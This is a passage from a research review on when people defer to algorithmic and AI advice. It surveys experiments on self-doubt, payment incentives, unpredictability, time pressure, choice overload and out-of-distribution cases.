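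Similarly, *Seeking advice* cites 2012 work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people relied more on advice when they reported knowing less. It also describes a possible reason. People usually favour their own answer because they know the grounds for it but not those for an adviser's. Someone who knows little about the question has few such grounds, and so has little reason to favour their own answer.

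### Lower confidence

A more direct test is to check whether people's confidence predicts whose answer prevails when they disagree with an AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of patterns with one missing, and the students chose the missing pattern from eight candidates. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and they earned money for each correct answer.

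The students and the AI disagreed 206 times. The students switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%, after the researchers adjusted for whether the student's first answer and the AI's answer were correct.

The difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts. But the analysis was exploratory, since the researchers decided to look for this relationship after the experiment. The percentages are also rough, because the 206 disagreements were spread over five levels of confidence and some levels had few. The researchers also didn't control how confident the students were, so a puzzle that makes a student unsure may also make them more willing to switch for some other reason, such as the effort of solving it again.

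The students' doubt was not a very good guide to their accuracy. They solved only 37% of the puzzles on their own, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right 65% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues warn that the link between confidence and switching doesn't show that the students relied on the AI well.

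A much larger experiment complicates the claim about doubt. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unexplained workings behind the AI's advice.) Participants then received an AI's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. First answers near 50% express more doubt than those near 0% or 100%, so one might expect them to change the most.

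The largest changes came from people who had seemed almost certain. When participants had given a probability of 10% or less and then saw that the AI's answer was "over", their average answer rose by 29 percentage points, from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had given 90% or more and the AI's answer was "under", it fell by 20 points. Participants whose first answers were just on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's moved by only about 8 points.

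Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, would produce the opposite pattern. The AI labeled 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21 as "over". If its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, an "over" label should therefore multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. A participant who started at 2.5% would rise to only 6.6%, but one who started at 45% would rise to 69%.

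| First answer | After the AI says "over", by Bayes' rule | Change by Bayes' rule | Average change in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.6% | 4 points | 29 points |
| 45% | 69% | 24 points | 8 points |

The first answers probably overstated people's certainty. Participants typically gave them within four seconds, and about one in seven was 96% or higher, although people put only 62% of the faces on the correct side of 21. Someone who quickly drags a slider to 2% may only mean that the face looks young, and may be ready to reconsider. If the first answers are nonetheless taken literally, people gave the AI far too much influence when they were sure and too little when they were in doubt.

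The result also depends on how one measures influence. A person who moves from 45% to 53% has changed their mind about which answer is more likely, while a person who moves from 2.5% to 31.8% has not. If influence is measured by how often people switch answers, doubtful people may be easier to influence. The averages don't show how often people switched, because participants left 79% of their answers unchanged, and a minority of complete reversals could produce an average change of 29 points.

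Comparing people rather than cases does support the claim that doubt increases the influence of an algorithm's suggestion. Kovach and colleagues estimated how far each participant moved towards the nearest probability that the participant seemed to consider consistent with the AI's statement. Participants moved 34% of the way on average, and about 3 percentage points less for every 10 points of additional confidence in their own judgement on a 100-point scale. But they rated their confidence after finishing all 160 faces, so agreeing or disagreeing with the AI may have affected the ratings.

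### When advice removes the doubt

In these studies, people feel doubt before they receive advice, but advice can also change how much doubt they feel. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, people who received the algorithm's numbers reported slightly more confidence in their own initial guesses than people who received the crowd's, and spent less time on them. The groups did not clearly differ on the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice, so seeing the algorithm's advice seems to have made people surer of their initial guesses on later photographs.

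*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that the model's answers would nearly always be wrong.

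In Study 1b, people without the AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank for 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. The results for all five experiments are below. The AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4, while people had to ask for it in the other experiments.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
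|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. When they weren't paid for accuracy, people without the AI reported an average of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the AI reported an average of 75.9 and got 10% right.

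Participants may have been delegating sensibly even though the advice was usually wrong, because they did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. A person who asks a usually reliable source and gets an answer has good reason to stop saying "I don't know", and several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the delegation cannot have been sensible because the advice was usually wrong, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

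In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right. Using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge can't explain this fall, because that would have turned "I don't know" into wrong answers and left the correct answers alone. The experiments did not collect an answer before people saw the advice, so it is unclear whether those people would have been guessing or would have felt sure.

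This is a problem for anyone who relies on doubt as a signal to check. If an organization told its staff to recheck answers whenever their confidence was below 50 out of 100, the averages in Study 2 suggest that they would recheck a typical answer given without the AI, which had a 28% chance of being right, but not a typical answer given with the AI, which had a 10% chance. The instruction fails because the advice has raised people's confidence before they decide whether to check.

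The timing of confidence questions also matters. If researchers ask only after showing the advice, people who followed it may report high confidence because they followed it, which could hide the link between doubt and influence or even make it appear reversed. But asking before the advice can also change people's behaviour. In Study 2, people without the AI said "I don't know" much less often than in the first two experiments, and the researchers suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

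Advice does not always make people more confident. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, average confidence barely changed when the AI's answer appeared, from 3.66 to 3.61. It rose to 3.81 only after an explanation followed, and the explanation did not improve accuracy. One difference is that those students had already committed to an answer, which the AI often contradicted. On most of the film questions, people probably had no firm answer for the AI to contradict.

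### Paying people to be right

Three of the film experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost anything by declining to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

Payment made people rely less on the AI. Paid participants consulted it on an average of 4.93 out of six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 without payment, and on 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. Payment also increased the number of correct answers when the AI was available. This happened even in Study 4, where participants could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, so paid participants must have overridden it more often. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere, so participants may not have overridden the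 AI from their own knowledge.

Payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. When the AI was available, payment raised the rate of these answers by about 6 percentage points in Studies 3 and 4 and had no clear effect in Study 2. In Study 3, paid people with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Paid people without the AI answered 27% correctly and 32% incorrectly, losing an average of half a cent per question.

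Participants' confidence may explain this result. Paid participants with the AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, and someone who really had a 73.5% chance of being right would have good reason to take the bet. A penalty for wrong answers encourages people to act on their doubts, but these participants had few. The amounts were small, however, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that larger sums or a risk to people's reputations might have had more effect.

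### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people use algorithms less when outcomes are harder to predict, which appears to contradict the claim that uncertainty makes people rely more on them. Their paper, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. As Chicago Booth describes the experiments, participants were given forecasting tasks that varied in unpredictability and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always used the best available strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as unpredictability rose. People then became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average, because they believed their own were more likely to be perfect.

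Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". People feel a big difference between an exact forecast and one that misses by 2, but hardly any between misses of 10 and 12. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error, and they believe their own forecast has an even chance of being exactly right.

| | Algorithm's error | Person's error when not exactly right | Average dissatisfaction with algorithm | Average dissatisfaction with own forecast |
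|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable outcome | 1 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Unpredictable outcome | 4 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

This person chooses the algorithm in the first case and their own forecast in the second. Their own forecast has a larger average error than the algorithm's in both cases (3.5 against 1 in the first, 5 against 4 in the second). Their mistake is believing that they still have an even chance of being exactly right when the outcome has become unpredictable. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found further signs of the same preference in 16 studies. For example, people tended to predict the single most likely outcome, even when another prediction would have had a smaller average error.

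The difference between doubt and unpredictability can explain much of the apparent conflict. The number of people in a photograph is fixed, so even when a larger crowd makes a person's own count worse, they can still believe that an algorithm will get it exactly right. If the outcome is unpredictable, the algorithm loses its chance of being exactly right too. In both situations, people could be relying on whichever source seems more likely to be exactly right. Abeliuk and colleagues found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder, which would fit this account if the questions their forecasters found harder were also less predictable.

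*Algorithmic appreciation or aversion?* (Schecter, Bogert and Lauharatanahirun, 2023) offers some further evidence that people distinguish between sources of uncertainty. In three tasks with 451 participants in total, acceptance of algorithmic advice varied with people's tolerance for uncertainty and their sensitivity to its source. However, these were differences between participants, and the study did not compare doubt with unpredictability in the way needed here.

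But the experiments also asked people to do different things. Bogert and colleagues' participants saw a particular number and could move partway towards it, while Dietvorst and Bharti's had to choose between the algorithm's predictions and their own. Having to choose may put people off the algorithm for reasons unrelated to unpredictability. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice on geopolitical forecasts did not predict how they used the advice. Someone might refuse to let an algorithm make a forecast and still move halfway towards its number after seeing it.

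The distinction between doubt and unpredictability plausibly explains the conflicting results, but these experiments don't establish it. A proper test would use one task and one measure of influence, and would vary people's confidence and the unpredictability of the outcome separately. If the distinction is right, doubt should increase the weight people give advice at every level of unpredictability, and unpredictability should reduce that weight among people who are equally confident. If the effect of unpredictability disappears once people can move partway toward the advice, the all-or-nothing choice probably caused it.

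### Time pressure

People may also follow advice because they have no time to work out their own answer. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested this with a simulated service job in which participants made recommendations to customers, some with an algorithm's help. Participants followed the algorithm more when customers arrived faster, and also when the algorithm was better.

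This result supports the effort explanation less than it seems to, because people who were following the algorithm to save time should have served customers faster. According to *Algorithm Reliance*, they were faster than people who had no algorithm only when customers arrived quickly and the algorithm was the better one. Working faster would have benefited them in every condition. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants and describes them as averse to using the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. They apparently spent much of the time they could have saved deciding whether to accept the advice.

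Some busy participants may also have followed the algorithm more because they had good evidence that it worked. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier working paper by Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022), reports that the effect of a heavy customer load grew over time, because busier participants had more chances to use the algorithm and learn how well it performed. Participants with many customers and the better algorithm worked especially quickly in the later rounds, as they increasingly accepted its advice by default. These results may not apply to a worker who rushes a single decision with an unfamiliar program, because that worker has no evidence of how well it performs.

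Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave that secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, with or without time pressure. Although time pressure may increase the use of advice, people can lose their doubts even when they aren't hurried.

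## Experiments on the number of options

A long list of options takes more time to read and compare, so people can run short of time even when nobody hurries them. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the claim that too many options make people put off a choice, regret it afterwards or simplify how they make it. Following an algorithm's suggestion is one way to simplify a choice, so people might do it more when they have more options. Research on shopping supports parts of this argument, but very few experiments test all of it.

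### When too many options cause trouble

Iyengar and Lepper published the best-known experiments in 2000, and *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes them in detail. At a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, 30% of the customers who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from six. Only 12% of those who chose from 30 then accepted a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

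Scheibehenne later repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no such effect, and Greifeneder found none with chocolates. When Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, the average effect of having more options was almost zero, although results varied widely between experiments. Overload seemed to occur only when people did not already know what they liked and no option was clearly the best, and even then it did not always occur.

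Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. They found that large selections cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or people mainly want to save effort. Once they took these four conditions into account, the overall effect of selection size was significant.

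Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain how both reviews could be right. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak is at a higher number for some people and choices than for others. Suppose the peak is at 10 options for newcomers and 20 for experienced buyers, and satisfaction falls equally fast on either side. In an experiment that compares six options with 24, the larger selection will make newcomers less satisfied and experienced buyers more satisfied. The average effect will be zero, even though the number of options affects both groups.

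Other studies also find both benefits and drawbacks of having more options. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people felt more overwhelmed as options increased, but their satisfaction was highest at 12 options. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, found that a wider choice of charities improved donations and donors' experience. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* reports that a larger selection on a food delivery platform attracted new customers but made customers order less often.

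These studies mostly measure whether people choose at all and how they feel about it. They don't show whose advice people would follow. A suggestion might relieve overload by making one option stand out.

### More products to choose from

Studies of recommendations use "the number of options" to mean either how many options are available or how many the system recommends. Only experiments that vary the number available can test whether overload makes people defer more to a recommendation. For example, a shop that recommends one camera could increase its stock from six cameras to 30 and see whether customers follow the recommendation more often. If it instead kept 30 cameras in stock and recommended four of them, it would learn how customers respond to a longer list of recommendations.

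*Using Recommendation Agents to Cope with Information Overload* (Aljukhadar, Senecal and Daoust, 2012) comes closest to testing whether having more options increases an algorithm's influence. In the experiment, 466 consumers chose from 6, 18 or 30 products in an online store, with 15, 25 or 35 pieces of information about each. They could use a recommendation agent, a program that suggests a product. Overload made them more likely to use the agent and to choose the product it recommended.

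Some shoppers would have chosen the recommended product anyway, but coincidence is unlikely to explain the increase. A shopper who ignored the agent and picked at random would match its recommendation one time in six with six products and one time in 30 with 30, so adding products should have reduced accidental matches.

The harder problem is that the experiment combined the number of products with the amount of information about each. Six products with 35 features each give a shopper 210 facts to compare, while 18 products with 15 features each give 270. The second shopper has three times as many options but a similar amount to read. People's feeling of overload also did not rise in a straight line with the amount of information. The finding that overload increased conformity therefore doesn't show how much adding one more product would affect conformity.

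Following the agent more often may also have been sensible, because Aljukhadar and colleagues found that using it improved people's choices more when overload was greater. People who chose the recommended product were also more confident in their choice, which would make them less likely to check that choice.

An experiment in *Algorithm Overdependence* kept the number of products the same and varied the amount of information about them. In it, 533 people chose one of six portable chargers, with either two or nine features listed for each. Some received deliberately bad recommendations, for chargers that were identical to others on the list except that they cost more or held less power. Of these people, 45% chose an inferior charger, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation. People took longer to choose with nine features than with two (80 seconds versus 42), but they followed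 the bad recommendations about as often.

This result counts against the idea that any extra work makes people defer to advice. But nine features for six chargers come to only 54 facts, and people rated the choice only slightly harder than with two features. Aljukhadar and colleagues' task had 90 facts in its smallest version and 1,050 in its largest. Both results could be right if people start to rely on advice only when they have a lot of information to compare.

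Shoppers may also be wrong about how much work a recommendation agent saves them. Poirier (2025), in *Two Essays on the Consumer's Decision-Making Assisted by Recommendation Agents*, combined 125 studies and found that agents made decisions feel easier but did not clearly reduce the time people spent or the information they examined. Based on earlier research, Poirier suggests that agents save the most effort when there are many products. The analysis could not test this because it did not compare the studies by number of products.

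### More advisers to choose from

In *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) expected people to choose algorithms more often when they had more options. They based this on Sela, Berger and Liu's finding that people with many options tend to pick one that is easy to justify. If every algorithm on a list has a better record than every human expert, an algorithm is the easier choice to justify.

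The researchers tested this with 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Each student advised an imaginary patient who had had a skin cancer removed and needed someone to assess whether it had spread. Half chose between one doctor and one computer program, and the other half chose from three of each. The students knew that every doctor was right in 60% of cases and every program in 70%, and they earned €4 if the assessment was right. Choosing a program was therefore worth €2.80 on average, and choosing a doctor €2.40.

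| | Chose a program, two advisers | Chose a program, six advisers | Average time, two advisers | Average time, six advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64% | 63% | 12 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Women | 70% | 47% | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |
| All | 67% | 56% | 14 seconds | 27 seconds |

Both men and women took longer to choose when there were six advisers, but men chose a program about as often as they did with fewer advisers, and women chose one less often. If the number of advisers had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the table for the whole group would arise by chance about 11% of the time. For women alone, the figure is about 2%.

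The difference between men and women is less certain than it looks. Only 87 women took part, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. If the extra advisers affected both sexes equally, a gap this large between the women's drop and the men's would arise by chance roughly 10% of the time, based on the published counts.

The extra doctors also differed from the first. One worked with a colleague to avoid careless errors, and another followed an international medical commission's plan. Their stated success rate was still 60%, but students may have found them more reassuring than a doctor working alone. Some students may also have found the six descriptions confusing and picked one at random. Those students would have chosen a program half the time, which is close to the 47% for women.

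Even without these problems, the experiment would not test whether more options increase the influence of a suggestion. Filiz and colleagues increased the number of advisers rather than the number of answers. The students never saw a diagnosis and only decided who should make one. They did not face the choice of a doctor who has to pick one of ten diagnoses when a program suggests one of them.

*More Isn't Always Better* also varied the number of AI advisers, but participants still chose between two predictions. Adding AIs did not consistently make people rely on them more. Final answers matched the majority of the AIs more often, but the researchers did not take this as greater reliance because no other measure rose. Some participants' comments suggested that they relied on the AIs more at first as the number grew, then went back to deciding for themselves.

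### Longer lists of recommendations

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in this area, which varied the number of recommendations shown to 1.6 million shoppers on an online platform. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* identifies the platform as Alibaba's. When a shopper asked a seller about a product but did not buy anything within five minutes, the platform sent a message showing one to four products. The first was always the product the shopper had asked about, and an algorithm chose any others.

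Shoppers were most likely to buy something from the message when it showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. As much as 64% of the decline came from fewer people clicking on any product. Many shoppers therefore seem to have given up before comparing the products in detail. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the decline was larger for expensive products and during the working week.

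These results show that a longer list of suggestions can make people ignore all of them. They do not show that people with more options defer less, because the number of products for sale on the platform did not depend on the length of the message. In addition, the one-product message only reminded shoppers of a product they had already found, rather than suggesting a new one.

Longer lists can look better or worse depending on what is measured. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations of academic articles and found that readers clicked on a smaller share of them as lists grew. But a list of ten received twice as many clicks in total as a single recommendation, even though the click rate per recommendation was four-fifths lower. The lower rate could be a sign of overload, as the researchers suggest, but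 it would also occur if most readers wanted only one or two articles.

People may tolerate much longer lists from a chatbot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, showed 315 people a screenshot in which ChatGPT recommended 3, 30 or 60 songs. Their stated intention to buy one of the songs was highest with 60, at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 with three. In another study, people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto. When ChatGPT recommended places, their intention to visit them rose from 4.8 with three places to 5.3 with 70. When an experienced friend recommended them, it was 5.6 with three, 5.8 with 20 and 5.2 with 70.

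The evidence that people prefer 60 suggestions to a moderate number is weaker. In a further study, intentions were nearly the same for 10 places (4.9) and 60 places (5.1) when ChatGPT recommended them, but fell from 5.2 to 4.4 when an online travel agency recommended them. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing ChatGPT's long lists as accurate. All of these were ratings of imagined situations, so nobody had to choose from 60 suggestions. A list of 70 places is also more likely than a list of three to include somewhere a person would like to go.

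### From shoppers to doctors, judges and officials

No experiment in medicine, law or public administration appears to vary the number of possible answers and measure how often people defer to an algorithm. Comparing existing experiments cannot replace such an experiment. Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles had eight possible answers and Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy study had two possible labels, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and algorithms.

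The shopping results may not carry over to professional decisions. A shopper can leave without buying anything, while a doctor with a sick patient often has to act. Specialists also know the possible diagnoses well, which makes overload less likely. But they may have little time and no clearly best option, which makes overload more likely.

In the experiment with 466 shoppers, people used and followed a recommendation agent more when they were overloaded with information. The number of options may contribute to this separately from the amount of information, but that is an inference. It is a larger inference that doctors, judges or officials would respond in the same way.

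Researchers could test the effect of the number of options directly by giving doctors the same cases with either three or ten possible diagnoses. A program would suggest one diagnosis, with the same accuracy in both versions. The doctors would give a first diagnosis and rate their confidence before seeing the suggestion. Ten diagnoses would probably lower their confidence, so the researchers would need to compare how often equally confident doctors switched to the program's diagnosis. Under the simple assumptions set out earlier, the number of options cancels out of that comparison, so doctors who wanted only to be right would switch equally often in both versions. If they switched more often with ten, the researchers could make each diagnosis quicker to check. A fall in the extra switching would suggest that the doctors had been following the program to save work.

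## Experiments on unusual cases

A program's suggestions often get worse in unusual cases, whereas a longer list of possible diagnoses doesn't necessarily make them worse. A person who gives a suggestion its usual weight in an unusual case may therefore be relying on it when it has stopped working. Researchers have run fewer experiments on unusual cases than on doubt, and the results are mixed.

### How an algorithm can go wrong without any sign

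Suppose a program learns to predict height from age, using the records of 1,000 boys aged between 2 and 10. Boys of that age grow about 6 centimetres a year, so a straight line fits them well:

height in centimetres = 77 + 6 × age

The program predicts a height of 107 centimetres for a five-year-old, and its predictions for boys are typically off by 5 centimetres. It predicts 197 centimetres for a 20-year-old man, which is about 20 centimetres too tall, because boys stop growing in their teens but the program's line keeps rising.

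Nobody could tell this from the output, because some men are 197 centimetres tall and the program does the same sum for the man as for the boy. A margin of error would hardly help, since the usual formula allows for differences between boys and slight uncertainty about the slope, but assumes that the line stays straight. If the boys' ages are evenly spread, the formula puts the typical error at 5.1 centimetres for the man and 5.0 for a boy. Records of a million more young boys would shrink that difference but would not improve the prediction for the man.

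Predictions that go beyond the training data can still be accurate. The program's training data included no 11-year-olds either, but its prediction of 143 centimetres is about right.

Rules for combining human and algorithmic forecasts can fail in a similar way. Byun and Wilder fitted such rules on some topics and then tested them on a new one. Accuracy fell on some new topics but not on others. The drops sometimes coincided with a large change in how closely people's forecasts tracked the model's. An organization could measure that change before it knew any outcomes, but it would be an unreliable warning, since large changes and drops in accuracy did not always occur together.

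### Too little correction

A person who knows that men stop growing can correct the program by leaving its predictions for boys unchanged and subtracting 20 centimetres from its predictions for 20-year-olds. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people make such corrections. Participants adjusted an AI's predictions for cases that resembled its training data ("inliers") and cases that did not ("outliers"). The best adjustment cancels the error the AI tends to make on that kind of case, so it should be larger for outliers.

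The researchers expected people to adjust the predictions for both kinds of case by amounts that were too similar. Someone who sees equal numbers of boys and men might take 10 centimetres off every prediction, which would make each answer 10 centimetres too low for the boys and 10 centimetres too high for the men. Someone who saw only one group could settle on the best adjustment for it, which is 20 centimetres off for men and nothing off for boys.

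In the online experiment, people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only inliers or only outliers. The main difficulty was evidently changing the correction from one case to the next, rather than the outliers themselves, because people who saw only outliers came much closer to the right correction.

This result shows that an algorithm's influence does not fall as much as it should when a case is unusual for the algorithm. It doesn't show that people defer more to the algorithm in such cases, which would mean that its influence rises. If people take 10 centimetres off every prediction, the algorithm has the same influence on both kinds of case. If they take 5 off for boys and 12 off for men, they move further from the algorithm's prediction in the unusual cases, as they should, but still not far enough. In both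 examples they also correct the ordinary cases too much, which gives the algorithm too little influence there.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants a warning when the values describing a case were outliers and an endorsement when they were inliers.

| Notice shown | Reduction in average distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on unusual cases | 35% |
| Endorsement of ordinary cases | 28% |
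| Both | 49% |

Participants did better with both notices than with warnings alone, which is a little surprising. If every unusual case carries a warning, the absence of one already tells people that a case is ordinary, so an endorsement adds no information. Perhaps it helped because people don't draw conclusions from a missing message. The total reduction in error was close to the 53% expected if each notice had removed its usual share of the error left by the other.

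About half of the distance remained even with both notices. If participants in the second experiment started as far off as those who faced the mixture in the first, they would still have ended up 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case. People who are warned that the algorithm may be wrong still have to work out in which direction and by how much.

Warnings could do harm in borderline cases. An 11-year-old would trigger a warning because he is outside the range of the program's training data, and someone who responded by taking 20 centimetres off a good prediction would make it worse. In a third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested cases just outside the range, which they call "fringeliers", and found that warnings and endorsements still helped.

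These notices work by checking the values that describe a case, which is easy for an age and much harder for a photograph. Even with simple numbers, a case can be unusual because of how its values combine. The training data may include many ten-year-olds and many children who weigh 12 kilograms, but no ten-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms. A program that checked age and weight separately would not flag that case as unusual.

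In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants who could see the inner workings of a simple model were better at working out what it would predict. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A warning may help partly because it is short enough to avoid this problem.

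### Agreement on unfamiliar kinds of cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) expected people to agree with an AI less often on kinds of cases missing from its training data. They reasoned that the patterns it had learned might not apply to those cases and that people would notice some of the resulting mistakes.

The experiments used three tasks. In one, people judged whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release, by being arrested again or failing to appear in court. In another, they judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

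The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving part of the data out of the AI's training. They trained it only on defendants aged 25 or over for the first task, defendants aged 26 or over for the second, and biographies of at least 281 characters for the third. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore unfamiliar. The researchers recruited 1,296 participants online for each task, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

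| Task | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar | Agreement on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% | About 10 points lower |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% | About 10 points lower |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% | Slightly higher |

The expectation held for both tasks about defendants but not for the biographies, where agreement with the AI usually differed by no more than 2 points between the two kinds of case. In the task about release before trial, people also agreed less often with the AI's wrong predictions when the defendants were young. Liu and colleagues conclude that people seem to recognize that the AI is more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar defendants.

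A simpler explanation is that people's own judgments differed more from the AI's when defendants were young. Participants who never saw the AI's predictions also matched them less often for these defendants, so at least part of the fall in agreement would have happened without any advice.

Agreement with an AI can be lower where the AI changes more decisions. Suppose that without advice people would match the AI on 70% of older defendants and 60% of younger ones, and that when shown its predictions they switch to its answer in 30% of disagreements in both groups. They will then agree with it on 79% of older defendants and 72% of younger ones, even though it changes 12 in 100 decisions about younger defendants and 9 in 100 about older ones.

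In the reoffending task, the fall in agreement was also not statistically significant in two of the three groups that saw the AI's predictions while deciding, but it was significant in all three groups that decided without them. Seeing the predictions could have moved people's answers closer to the AI's on the unfamiliar cases, but Liu and colleagues did not set out to test that, and a difference in statistical significance between groups is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

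The researchers suggest that people may turn to the AI when a biography is too short for them to feel sure of the answer, which would fit the evidence on doubt. But people without help were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, and their answers matched the AI's correct predictions more often, even though they never saw those predictions. Better unaided answers could therefore explain the slightly higher agreement on short biographies. People may still have doubted their judgement of the short texts while getting more of them right.

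On familiar cases, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, in large part because the AI was less accurate, but no group clearly beat the AI. The participants were members of the public, and a judge who sees young defendants every week might do better.

Another experiment apparently found the opposite of what Liu and colleagues expected. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) cites *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) for the "surprising" finding that people relied on an AI more when cases differed from its training data, even though it performed worse on them. This is the most direct support for the claim that unusual cases increase an algorithm's influence, but it is a single result. It also conflicts with the tasks about defendants, unless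 agreement and reliance moved in opposite directions there, as they could in the example above.

People might also keep relying on an algorithm in unusual cases because it performed well in ordinary ones. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who learn little about a model's accuracy judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. For example, people who can see that the height program gives sensible answers about five-year-olds may also trust it about adults, although those answers don't show how accurate it is for adults.

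People can, to some extent, work out in advance where an algorithm can be trusted. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to choose keywords marking the comments on which a program could be relied on to detect abuse. The program then acted only on comments containing those words. When the program was trained on comments like the ones it was checking, this was more precise than either the program alone or simple keyword rules without the program. When it was trained on a different set of comments, the workers' choices still made it more precise, but not enough to beat the keyword rules.

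### Patients who believe their own case is unique

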